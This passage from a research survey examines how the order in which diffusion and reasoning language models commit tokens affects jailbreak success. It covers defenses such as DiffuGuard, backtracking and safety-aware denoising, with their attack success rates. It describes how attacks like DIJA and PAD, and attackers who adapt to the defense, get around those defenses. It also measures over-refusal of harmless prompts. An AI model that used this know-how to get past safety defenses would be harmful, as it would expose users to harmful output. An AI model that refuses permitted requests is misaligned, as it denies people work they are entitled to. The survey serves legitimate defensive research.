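| Test | LLaDA, no defense | LLaDA, reordering | LLaDA, repair | Dream, no defense | Dream, reordering | Dream, repair |
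|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 23.95% | 21.00% | 23.95% | 3.30% | 2.35% | 3.30% |
| PAD attack | 93.65% | 90.00% | 63.08% | 99.23% | 98.08% | 34.62% |
| DIJA attack | 98.65% | 98.08% | 51.92% | 99.23% | 80.19% | 8.08% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.68% | 71.65% | 74.53% | 77.48% | 76.35% | 77.48% |

On LLaDA, reordering lowered the success of the two attacks made for diffusion models by less than 4 points, while repair lowered it by 31 and 47 points. Reordering did more than repair only on WildJailbreak, where the gain was about 3 points, with a similar loss in mathematics accuracy. The ablation also covered an attack called AutoDAN, but that column cannot isolate the effect of reordering, because LLaDA's rate of 16.73% matches the main result for DiffuGuard combined with Self-reminder. The main result for DiffuGuard alone was 31.54%.

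Adding more randomness by raising α₀ to 0.9 lowered LLaDA's attack rate on WildJailbreak further, to 13.35%, but also lowered its mathematics accuracy to 67.25%. A completely random order had left the attack rate at 20.65%. If the benefit came only from giving refusal words a chance to be committed first, full randomness should have worked about as well, so something else must contribute.

### Results from other teams

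DiffuGuard did less well when others tested it. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream against three attacks, including DIJA, with and without DiffuGuard. On JailbreakBench, DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's average rate from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. Self-reminder raised LLaDA's average on JailbreakBench from 41.4% to 50.7%.

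The benefit may have been smaller on LLaDA because of the block size. Lee and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens, so a repair of the first block covered only a quarter of the reply.

The increase in Dream's harmful answers under DiffuGuard may come from repairs to replies that were already safe. Against one attack on JailbreakBench, none of Dream's answers were harmful without a defense, but 35.4% were harmful with DiffuGuard. The audit does not check the reply, so it can trigger a repair of a refusal, which then blocks the refusal words at the positions where they appeared. This explanation is untested, and one of Li and colleagues' results counts against it, since Dream gave no harmful answers to PAD attacks built from HarmBench requests, with or without DiffuGuard.

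*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the repair on Dream, using DIJA with 100 HarmBench requests. The limited version could change only what the model had written, while the full version could also change the attacker's fixed text. They also used different audit thresholds. The table gives two judges' verdicts and the perplexity of the replies, which rises as text becomes less predictable to another language model.

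| Defense | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 80.7% | 11.4 |
| Full repair | 33.3% | 84.0% | 537 |
| Limited repair | 69.3% | 81.3% | 46.6 |

Full repair produces a large improvement by one judge's scores and none by the other's. The replies have a perplexity of 537, so they are probably close to gibberish, which could explain the difference. Broken text gives an attacker little usable help, but it can still contain enough harmful words for a classifier to flag it. Much of the apparent gain also disappears when the repair doesn't change the attacker's text, so restored refusals are unlikely to account for most of it.

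### A principle or a bias towards refusal

A method that simply makes refusals more common would also lower attack success rates, but it would refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Wang and colleagues measured the side effects of early commitment only on mathematics and news sorting, where refusal words rarely come up. They set τ using programming problems, which don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous either. Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on 500 harmless requests written by language models and found no significant problem, but those requests were not designed to resemble harmful ones.

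XSTest includes 250 safe prompts for measuring unnecessary refusals. Yusuf and colleagues found that Dream refused 55.5% of them without a defense, 64.1% with DiffuGuard's full repair and 54.6% with the limited repair. Full repair made Dream somewhat less helpful, while the limited version, which did less against the attack, had almost no effect on refusals. Measured refusal rates also depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues put Dream's rate on XSTest at 33% with no defense. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that unnecessary refusals under Self-reminder vary widely between models and datasets, so DiffuGuard's headline result may come with a loss of helpfulness that depends on the model.

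Early commitment relies on word lists, so it looks more like a targeted bias than a general principle about order. In the test where the full method gave 6%, a simpler method that raised the probability of half the refusal tokens gave 7%. The lists would also need rebuilding for each model and language. The model's own predictions still determine when the method acts, so it should leave most ordinary requests unchanged. Fork-First Sampling also fixes an important word early, but someone has to choose its target in advance.

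Attackers who adapt are a harder test. In PAIR, GPT-4o rewrites a request after seeing LLaDA's replies. Early commitment lowered the attack's success rate against LLaDA from 48% to 36%, but PAIR had at most nine tries per request and did not target the word lists or the three-step rule.

Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew how DiffuGuard worked and revised their prompts to keep the audit's score D low. Even with Self-reminder on, PAD's success rate rose from 24.42% to 65.58% on LLaDA and from 37.31% to 84.62% on Dream. Li and colleagues describe the defense as robust because the rates without it were above 98%, but on Dream it stopped only about one in seven of these attacks.

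### One attack, with success rates from 4% to 99%

The results for the two methods are hard to compare because the same attack performed so differently even without a defense. All the rates below are for DIJA on unprotected models.

| Source | Requests | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 8.00% | 5.00% |
| Lee and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 35.8% |
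| Wang and colleagues | StrongREJECT | 8.63% | 3.83% |
| Lee and colleagues | StrongREJECT | 89.0% | 42.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | HarmBench | 40.50% | 26.50% |
| Lee and colleagues | HarmBench | 86.4% | 46.5% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | HarmBench | – | 82.0% |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench | 98.65% | 99.23% |

The choice of judge cannot explain the gap on LLaDA, because the people who checked Wang and colleagues' JailbreakBench replies also put the rate below 15%. The choice of requests cannot explain the gap either, because it appears on each benchmark both teams used.

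Wang and colleagues probably used different decoding settings from Li and colleagues, since they report much lower mathematics accuracy for the same models (54.66% against 74.68% for LLaDA, and 29.34% against 77.48% for Dream). Poor decoding can make a model look safe by producing empty or broken replies. But 95% of LLaDA's safe replies to DIJA on JailbreakBench followed its usual refusal pattern, so most of them were real refusals.

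That pattern suggests the teams ran the attack differently. LLaDA could apparently write its normal refusal opening in Wang and colleagues' version, and the stronger versions may have left it less room to do so. If so, early commitment has not been tested against the strongest form of the attack. It might have little effect there because it needs a blank position near the start of the reply. Running the same attack prompts through both setups could settle this, but for now the gap is unexplained. Dream's rates on HarmBench also differ widely between Lee and colleagues and Yusuf and colleagues, so the problem isn't confined to one paper.

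### Policies that learn when to commit

Researchers wrote both of these rules by hand. A trained policy could instead learn when to commit, as Goldberg and Elhadad's parser did, but researchers currently train such policies for accuracy and speed. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (Sakurai, Xu and Yoon, 2026) compares ways of training a small network to decide which of a diffusion model's predictions to commit, without changing the diffusion model.

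Earlier policies such as Learn2PD learn from finished replies, and their training marks a prediction as ready to commit if it matches the token in the final text. Sakurai and colleagues point out that a correct token can still be premature. Suppose the original run committed tokens A, B and C in that order, and at an earlier step the model predicts A and C correctly but gets B wrong. Committing A and C together creates a partial text that never occurred in the original run, which may change later predictions. Of the predictions that the older training marks as ready, 28.7% were premature in this way.

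Their alternative marks a group of predictions as ready only if committing them leads directly to a partial text that the original run reached later. They combined this rule with two inputs, the model's confidence and its internal activations, to produce a network with 856,000 parameters, about 0.01% of LLaDA's size. On GSM8K, the network reached 98% of the accuracy of one-at-a-time decoding with about 42 runs of LLaDA per reply, compared with 53 for the same design using confidence alone.

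Sakurai and colleagues note that changes in decoding may affect the safety of the output, and that they did not explicitly evaluate this. There is some reason for concern, because their training runs used only mathematics problems and committed tokens when confidence exceeded 0.9. A policy that learns to reproduce such runs faster could also lose the refusals that are lost when tokens are committed in order of confidence.

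Training a policy for safety would need different examples. A mathematics problem has a known answer that identifies the successful runs, but responses to harmful requests would need a judge, which can make errors. The training would also have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and penalize refusing them. Otherwise, the policy could score well by committing to refusal words whenever they appeared.

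## Delaying commitments until more is known

A policy that learns when to commit must also learn when to wait. Researchers in AI planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, studied this problem long before diffusion models existed. They used the term "least commitment" for leaving a choice open until something forces it.

### Least commitment in planning

*Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) describes MOLGEN, a program that planned genetics experiments. In one experiment, the goal was to make bacteria produce rat insulin. The plan needed a type of bacterium and a vector, a piece of DNA that carries the insulin gene into the cell. MOLGEN recorded only that the two must be compatible and went on planning without yet picking either.

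A simulation later predicted that some bacteria would end up without the vector, so MOLGEN added a step to kill those bacteria with an antibiotic. The other bacteria had to survive, so MOLGEN worked backward and inferred that the vector must carry a gene for resistance to that antibiotic. Constraints like this one reduced the possible combinations of ingredients from 3,456 to 4. MOLGEN's database contained four vectors compatible with *E. coli*, but only three appear in the final solutions. If MOLGEN had picked the fourth at the start, it would have had to undo the choice.

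Waiting helps only if relevant information arrives in the meantime and the choice stays open until then. MOLGEN met both conditions. Planning one part of an experiment produced constraints on the other parts, and the program kept every option that still satisfied them. It guessed only when no forced step remained (Stefik, 1981, *Planning and Meta-Planning*).

Because of a programming error, MOLGEN ran for a time with the priorities of its planning steps reversed. Its decisions still seemed correct, but it kept starting steps, suspending them for lack of information and resuming them later, and it never finished a plan. The bad order wasted effort without causing mistakes because MOLGEN could detect when it lacked the information to make a choice. A masked diffusion model lacks this check and has only its confidence, which was unreliable when LLaDA did the long sums.

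Early commitment has advantages too. Veloso and Stone, in *FLECS*, report that no planning strategy was best for every problem. A planner that fixes the order of its actions early can simulate their effects and use the result to choose the next action, so it has more information for that choice than a planner that waits. Diffusion models face a similar trade-off, because a filled position gives the model much more context for the other positions than a blank does.

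### Holding back the answer

Mathematics problems are a good test of waiting because the answer depends on the reasoning. When LLaDA solved competition problems with room for 512 tokens, the answer typically became final 23% of the way through the denoising steps, and the middle of the reasoning at 50%. Yeom and colleagues found that the share of responses in which the answer came before most of the reasoning rose with difficulty, from 36.4% at the easiest level to 92.2% at the hardest.

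Allowing LLaDA to commit to tokens only near the left-most blank raised its accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. But that restriction changes the timing of every token, so the gain might not come from committing to the answer later. Yeom and colleagues therefore designed a test that delays a single position. They turned 640 grade-school problems into four-option questions and fixed the layout of the reply as 280 blanks for reasoning followed by one for the answer letter.

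In one condition, the researchers prevented the model from filling the answer blank until step 140 of 281. In the control condition, they held back one of the reasoning blanks until the same step. For each question, they chose the reasoning blank that the model had filled closest in time to the answer when nothing was held back, usually within one step. If holding back any early token were enough to help, the two delays should have worked equally well.

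| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Advantage of delaying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

On Dream, delaying the answer corrected 18.0% of all answers and turned 3.6% from right to wrong. Delaying a reasoning token made almost no difference, although it disrupted the order of the other tokens more. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that committing early can itself cause errors, because the weights, the layout and the length of the delay were the same in both cases.

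The test does not show how many errors early answers cause in ordinary use, because the reserved blank made both models answer much sooner than usual. LLaDA filled it 2% of the way through and Dream 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% when they wrote solutions to competition problems freely. The control also matched the answer's timing but not its importance. An answer letter may influence the surrounding text more than a typical reasoning token does, and Yeom and colleagues suggest delaying other influential positions as a stricter test. They could not explain why Dream did so badly without a delay, so Dream's large gain from the delay may not mean that it commits too early more often than LLaDA.

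### Too little room to wait

Delaying an answer does not always improve it. Yeom and colleagues tried several widths for the window near the left-most blank. The width changed when LLaDA gave its answer but did not clearly affect its accuracy. The benefit of restricting the order also depended on how long LLaDA's reply could be, as the table shows for the competition problems.

| Room for the reply | Reasoning written after the answer (median) | Gain in accuracy from restricting the order |
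|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 80% | 9.3 points |
| 512 tokens | 77% | 8.1 points |
| 768 tokens | 46% | 1.2 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 2% | 0.4 points |

When the output was long enough, LLaDA usually wrote its answer late even without the restriction. Dream wrote almost no reasoning after writing its answer at any output length, yet the restriction still raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points. The restriction must therefore fix some problem besides reasoning that is written too late.

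*HiLo-RD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether waiting helps when a model has limited space for its reply. It used 155 problems that LLaDA got wrong with 512 positions and right with 1,024. It reran them with 512 positions and kept the model from filling the end of the reply for the first tenth of the remaining steps. LLaDA got 43.2% of the problems right. In a control run, which held back whichever position ranked highest at each of those steps, it got 30.3% right. LLaDA had originally failed all of these problems with 512 positions, so almost any disturbance could lead it to solve some of them. The 12.9-point gap between the two runs is a better estimate of what waiting contributed than the full 43.2%.

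Their measurements also suggest how an early answer does damage. Once LLaDA had filled a position near the end of the reply, the unfilled positions attended more to the end and less to the reasoning already written. This shift grew over the next 32 steps. It resembles the error propagation that Lê and Fokkens measured in parsers.

A model can learn to avoid part of this problem. Training LLaDA to reproduce in the smaller space the internal activity it had in the larger one raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 68.8% to 78.2% and shortened its replies by about a quarter. The training may have improved its predictions as well as its timing, and the results do not separate the two effects.

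### Trying out a commitment first

A model can also test a commitment before making it. *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* proposes a method that, at each step, draws a few candidate sets of positions where the model is fairly confident. It provisionally fills in each set and runs the model on each resulting text. It then averages the entropy of the model's predictions across each text and chooses one candidate at random, favoring those with low entropy.

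The method relies on mistakes making later predictions less certain. To check this, the researchers planted errors in simple arithmetic problems. In addition problems, the average entropy of later predictions was 0.53 after a correct token and 1.82 after a wrong one. Subtraction and multiplication showed similar increases.

With 128 tokens available for the output, lookahead raised LLaDA's accuracy on grade-school math from 68.3% to 72.7%. With 256 tokens, it raised accuracy from 76.7% to 79.3%. The method takes two to three times as much computation, and most of the benefit came from the first two to four candidates. On competition problems, using more than two candidates made the results slightly worse.

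Low entropy would be a poor target for safety because it can be as low for a fluent harmful answer as for a refusal. The researchers also tested the method only on mathematics, coding and puzzles. A safety version would need to score each candidate text for harm, which may be difficult while most of the text is still blank. Results got worse when the researchers replaced entropy with a separate model that grades mathematical reasoning. They attribute this to the grader's reliance on coherent partial solutions.

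### Reasoning before refusing

A left-to-right model can delay the first word of its reply only by writing something else before it. A reasoning model writes out its thinking first, so it may choose between refusing and complying hundreds of tokens later than the models Qi and colleagues tested did.

OpenAI proposed using this delay for safety in 2024, in a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how it works. Each training request has a label for its safety category. A reasoning model receives the request with the policies for that category, then writes its reasoning and a reply. Training on these examples teaches a model to identify the relevant policy and reason about it before replying. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier work had not provided the policies or data needed to use the method, so it presents its own policies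 for eight categories of harm.

Delay works differently here than it did for MOLGEN. The model has the user's complete request before it starts, so the only new information it gains while reasoning is its own analysis of what the request is for and which policy applies. Reasoning should therefore matter most when the wording of a request disguises a harmful purpose or makes a harmless question sound dangerous.

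Some training results fit this expectation. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models trained on safe reasoning that they had generated themselves. Qwen3-8B's average score on the safety tests, where lower is better, fell from 19.57% to 4.50%, and its performance on reasoning problems stayed about the same or improved. A comparison method taught models to refuse immediately after a fixed passage of thinking. After that training, the small model Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It had apparently learned to refuse requests that sound dangerous without working out whether they are.

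A model can strike a good balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones without reasoning first. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to make the safety decision before they start reasoning. Its models refused most harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones. SafeChain, which trains on another model's full reasoning and replies, led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. The comparison suggests that the content of the training matters at least as much as when the model decides, but it does not show that deciding early is better, because the two methods differ in more than timing.

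### Decisions made before the visible reasoning

Reasoning does not delay a choice that the model has already made. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for early decisions in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a linear classifier on a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier correctly identified the refused request 84% to 95% of the time.

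A classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the information was in the network's activity and not in the text. The signal in that activity was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

A predictable outcome is not necessarily a settled one. The activations may represent how dangerous a request seems, and the reasoning may then reach the conclusion that such requests usually lead to. Ri and colleagues therefore tested whether the reasoning changed the outcome. They cut passages of reasoning short at various points and had the model write eight replies from each. If q is the share of those replies that are refusals, the score for a passage is

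4q(1 − q)

which is 0 if all the replies have the same outcome and 1 if they are evenly split. With only the first 20% of the reasoning in place, the average score was already below 0.2 for every model. For comparison, a passage that leads to the same outcome 95% of the time scores 0.19.

This suggests that the outcome is usually fixed early, but the score only measures whether replies from the same partial passage agree with each other. They could still differ from the reply that follows the full passage. The first fifth of the reasoning could also have had an important effect on the outcome.

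Ri and colleagues ran a more direct test by switching the reasoning off. They generated 32 replies to each request with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless. Reasoning did not improve any model on both kinds of request. With reasoning, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more, including with harmful requests, and GPT-OSS tended to refuse more, including harmless ones.

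The reasoning often reads as if the model is weighing the request, shifting from sentences that lean toward refusing to ones that lean toward helping. In about 74% of these shifts, at least 95% of the replies generated from that point already had the same outcome. Text that looks like deliberation is therefore weak evidence that a decision is still open. Ri and colleagues also found that existing methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly made models refuse more often, whether or not the request was harmful.

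*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds, by contrast, that the written reasoning does affect whether a model refuses. Its sentence-by-sentence analysis covers requests to which a model's response varied between runs but hardly varied once a particular passage of reasoning was complete. For these requests, the outcome depended on which reasoning the model wrote. The two findings are compatible if models settle most requests before they start reasoning and decide a minority while reasoning, and in that case waiting can improve the decision only for the minority.

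### How waiting can lose a refusal

A model can also move away from refusing during a delay. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to score how closely a model's internal activity at each token resembles its activity in a refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose as they reasoned about harmful requests and leveled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

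When Yin and colleagues made the models reply before finishing their reasoning, the refusal score dropped less and the models refused more often. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Weakening these heads brought attack success rates below 10% in poorly aligned models, which is good evidence that activity at the end of the reasoning suppresses refusals.

It is less clear that these models intended to refuse before the drop. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so it may detect harmful subject matter as well as an intention to refuse. Ri and colleagues give this reading some support. They found that the internal activity leading to refusals and to compliant replies was easiest to tell apart at the start and end of the reasoning, and harder in between. A high score in the middle may therefore mean only that the model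 recognizes the request as harmful.

The way reasoning begins may also contribute. *First Token Matters* (2026) traces how the prediction for the first reasoning token forms across a model's layers. In the deepest layers, agreeable words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose toward the top of the predictions whether the final reply was safe or harmful, so an agreeable first word does not by itself determine the outcome. But a model that starts this way does not refuse immediately, so any early tendency to refuse has to last until the reasoning is over.

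Waiting is even riskier for a diffusion model that writes no separate reasoning. The model keeps filling in the rest of the reply while the word that would make it a refusal is still blank, and early refusal signals can fade before the model commits to refusing.

A diffusion model may settle on an answer early even when asked to reason first. On grade-school problems, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt increased how often LLaDA fixed the answer before most of the reasoning, from 15.9% of responses to 24.5%. Its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3% when it could fill positions in any order. Reasoning would delay a refusal decision in such a model only if the commitment policy kept the reply blank until the reasoning was finished.

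## Revising commitments and training models to recover

A model that commits to the wrong word could still produce a safe reply if it could take the word back. Ordinary left-to-right models and standard masked diffusion models cannot do this. Researchers have added an undo step to both kinds of model. Other researchers keep the sampler unchanged and train the model to continue safely from text that is already partly harmful.

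### Backtracking in left-to-right models

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gave left-to-right models a special reset token. When a model writes it, the program serving the model drops the draft before the token from the reply and shows the user only the new text that follows. The draft stays in the model's context, so the model can take account of what went wrong. In Ross and colleagues' bound on compounding errors, a reset lowers u, the loss incurred in recovering from one mistake, because the user never receives the harmful draft.

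In the supervised stage of training, the model saw a harmful request and enough of a harmful answer for a safety classifier to flag it, and learned to write the reset token followed by a safe answer. The training objective excluded the harmful words, so the model did not learn to produce them. In the preference stage, the model learned from two kinds of reply pairs to prefer resetting over finishing a harmful answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting and then writing a harmful one.

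Llama-3-8B learned to reset mainly in the preference stage. On harmful test requests, it reset in 0.2% of replies after the supervised stage and in 49.9% after both stages. It gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with backtracking and 10.8% without it. Backtracking helped more when the researchers drew ten replies to each request and counted the request as failed if any reply was harmful. Under that test, Llama failed on 16% of requests with backtracking and 66% without it.

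Some resets interrupted text that was already safe. On the harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, and their scores on a general test of helpfulness hardly fell.

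A model can still give a harmful answer after a reset. When the reply began with a fixed compliant opening, backtracking cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 85.0% to 2.6%. Against AutoDAN, an automated attack, the rate fell only from 84.0% to 37.0%, although Llama reset in 84.5% of its replies. Since only 15.5% of replies had no reset, at least 21.5% of all replies were harmful after one. The true rates could also differ from the measured ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, to select training examples and to judge the results, so any kind of harm it misses would be left out of the training examples and not counted in the results.

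A full reset wastes a lot of text if the problem is one sentence in a long answer. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and Wallis, 2025) instead lets the model return to a safer point partway through its reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the command for doing this. The model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues writing. A small buffer holds back the output so that a program can remove those tokens before the user sees them.

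In the newer method, the researchers first insert a harmful passage into a safe answer and train the model to delete the passage and continue with the original text. The model then writes its own replies during reinforcement learning, and a critic (another language model) scores them.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without deleting anything | 1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | 1 |
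| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was not harmful | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in place | −1 |

A corrected violation receives the same score as a reply that never needed correcting, so the model has little reason to avoid harmful text that it can reliably delete. The scores also favor deletion in doubtful cases. If q is the chance that a passage is harmful and every correction succeeds, deleting it scores 1.5q − 0.5 on average and keeping it scores 1 − 2q, so deleting scores higher when q exceeds about 0.43.

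The next table gives the range of attack success rates across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The middle-filling attack places harmful text after a harmless beginning.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Middle-filling attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Deletion, constructed mistakes only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
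| Deletion, constructed mistakes and own replies | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Training on constructed mistakes was enough to defend the model against an attack that resembles them. On plain requests, where the model itself writes any harmful text, training on its own replies helped much more. The imitation-learning results predict this pattern, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the reinforcement learning stage added both new training examples and the critic's rewards.

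That stage mostly taught the model to remove harmful text, and made it only a little less likely to write such text. When the researchers prevented one fully trained model from using its deletion commands, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 24% of the model with only instruction training. Accuracy on four academic benchmarks changed by no more than 0.3 points in the two models tested, but such benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

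### Reopening positions in diffusion models

A diffusion model can revise its text without a new token, because the sampler can blank any position and have the model predict it again. DiffuGuard's repair step does this to a random 90% of the block. Lee and colleagues' defense, unlike DiffuGuard, checks the reply itself before blanking any of it.

Continuing to denoise does little to make a bad commitment harmless, even as the surrounding text fills in. In LLaDA's first block, some committed tokens had internal activity resembling that of harmful text. When an attack succeeded, 80% of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. When an attack failed, the figures were 64% and 60%.

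Throughout the reply, the defense adjusts the model's activations at blank positions to favor refusal, more strongly as the text so far looks more harmful. After the first 32 of 128 positions are filled, a small classifier checks whether the reply is unsafe. If it is, the sampler blanks those 32 positions and about 80% of the tokens in the user's prompt, and the model fills them all in again.

Checking a quarter of the way through, rather than at the end, lowered the DIJA attack's success rate from 76% to 59.3%. Lee and colleagues attribute these figures to Dream, but they also report 59.3% for LLaDA, and that figure fits LLaDA's other results better. Checking after every block lowered the rate further, to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from about 20% to 39%.

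Reopening the reply contributed little by itself, as the results for LLaDA under DIJA show.

| Version of the defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 85.5% |
| Without the check | 84.0% |
| Without blanking the prompt | 82.0% |
| Without adjusting activations | 73.5% |
| Complete | 63.4% |

When the attacker's text was left in place, the model mostly wrote another harmful answer. The attack's success rate fell from 77.9% to 26.5% as the share of the prompt that was blanked rose from 60% to 100%. But with the whole prompt blanked, the model may no longer be answering the request, so its reply may be safe without being a refusal. Refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%, though that measure would not count irrelevant answers to harmless requests. On Dream, the complete defense did not reduce DIJA's success rate, which was 36.0% with the defense and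 35.8% without it.

Another approach is to make harmful commitments less likely in the first place. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, change the model's predictions for blank positions using a collection of known unsafe texts. The new prediction is

p + β(p − u)

where p is the model's own probability for a token, u is the token's average frequency at that position in the unsafe texts, and β increases as the partial reply comes to resemble them. The average gives more weight to unsafe texts that match the positions already filled.

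In the earlier invented example, the second position had a probability of 0.6 for "can't" and 0.4 for "steps". If the unsafe texts have "steps" there 90% of the time and "can't" 10% of the time, a β of 0.5 raises the probability of "can't" to 0.85 and lowers that of "steps" to 0.15. The model could then commit to "can't" where it would otherwise have complied.

With exact values for u and β, this correction gives the predictions of a model restricted to safe text. In practice, both have to be approximated. For example, the exact formula would ignore any unsafe text that differed from the reply at even one filled position, so the researchers use a looser measure of similarity. They report far fewer unsafe outputs with fluency preserved, and found that 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts provided most of the benefit. The method does not reopen filled positions, so if it fails to prevent a compliant word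 early on, that word stays in place. It may also miss harmful replies that are very different from the texts in the collection.

### When revision leaves mistakes in place

Revision only works if the system can find the mistake, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to mistakes it made confidently. *The Confidence Shortcut* tested several revision methods on sums in which at least 28 consecutive columns pass on a carry. The table gives results for the small model trained with PUMA to fill positions in order of its confidence.

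| Method | What it reopens | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | Nothing | 90.1% |
| ReMDM-conf | Mostly digits with low confidence when committed | 90.9% |
| ReMDM-cap | Any digit, with equal probability | 91.1% |
| ReMDM-loop | Digits blanked repeatedly at a fixed rate | 93.1% |
| PRISM | Digits that a trained quality score rates poorly | 95.1% |
| Re-noising | Part of the finished answer | 96.5% |
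| Leave-one-out | The least plausible digit after checking each one | 99.9% |

Targeting low-confidence digits for revision worked no better than choosing digits at random. The leave-one-out check succeeded because it tests each digit against the rest of the finished answer. It blanks one digit, leaves the other 32 in place, and measures the probability the model now assigns to the removed digit. After checking all 33, it replaces the least probable digit and starts again. By then the neighboring digits reveal the carry, so a digit guessed without accounting for it gets a low probability. Each round takes 33 runs of the model.

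Even this check could not help a model that had never learned to use its neighbors. The PAPL model, whose training gave extra weight to easy predictions, went from 2.7% to 3.1%.

Leave-one-out checking showed another weakness on mazes, where the task was to label each open cell as on or off the path from start to goal. In 80% of the failures analyzed, the wrong cells formed one continuous stretch, and 96.8% of the open cells next to a wrong cell were also wrong. Blanking one cell therefore left wrong neighbors that supported the same mistake. On mazes with long corridors, the check raised the PUMA model's accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.5%. Changing the order so that the model labeled dead ends first gave 98.5%.

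A fluent harmful answer is probably more like the maze than the sum. If the sampler blanks one word in a set of dangerous instructions, the remaining words strongly suggest what belongs there. Lee and colleagues found that reopening a whole block achieved little while the attacker's text remained, which is consistent with this. A useful revision may have to remove everything that supports the mistake, which is close to starting again.

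Small revisions can do better when many outputs are acceptable. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, asked LLaDA for text that met a checkable requirement, such as certain keywords, a certain length or a certain sentiment. They used guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. They selected 396 prompts where generation had failed, reopened up to three filled positions partway through, and let the model continue with guidance.

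Some of the failed texts had at some stage been on course to meet the requirement. Reopening three positions at the earlier of two points raised their success rate from 0.369 to 0.545. For texts that had never been on course, it raised the rate from 0.091 to 0.243. The comparison runs continued from the same partial text with guidance but reopened nothing, so guidance alone does not explain the gains.

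The choice of positions hardly mattered. When only one position was reopened, a computationally intensive method based on simulated completions and a simple method based on confidence chose the same position only 14% to 36% of the time, yet recovered about as many texts. This suggests that the benefit came from giving the model another chance rather than from finding a specific mistake. Another chance helps less with a sum, which has only one right answer. A harmful request, like these texts, allows many acceptable replies, but Zhou and colleagues did not test safety, and their guidance pushed the model to follow the prompt, which is the opposite of what is needed when the prompt is harmful. Reopening can also undo a refusal, because blanking a position removes a good commitment as easily as a bad one.

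### Training on partly harmful text

Revision leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a model that favors a harmful continuation may write it again. Recovery training changes those predictions. Qi and colleagues did this for left-to-right models by training them on examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training has little effect on these models beyond the opening words of an answer.

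Diffusion models have a similar gap, but it depends on denoising steps as well as positions. *A2D* compared LLaDA's aligned and base versions as they filled in harmful answers to 150 requests. Their predictions differed greatly in the earliest steps and then quickly became similar, whether they filled positions from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. In random order, the early steps can fill positions anywhere in the reply, so the model's resistance seems to weaken as harmful text accumulates, regardless of where that text appears.

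In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, putting one token of a harmful answer into a 128-token reply at the first step raised the share of LLaDA's finished replies that were harmful from 2% to 21%. With an intervention at step 16, the rate was above 80% in all three models tested. MMaDA's rate was already close to 80% with no intervention, so only the results for LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 are informative.

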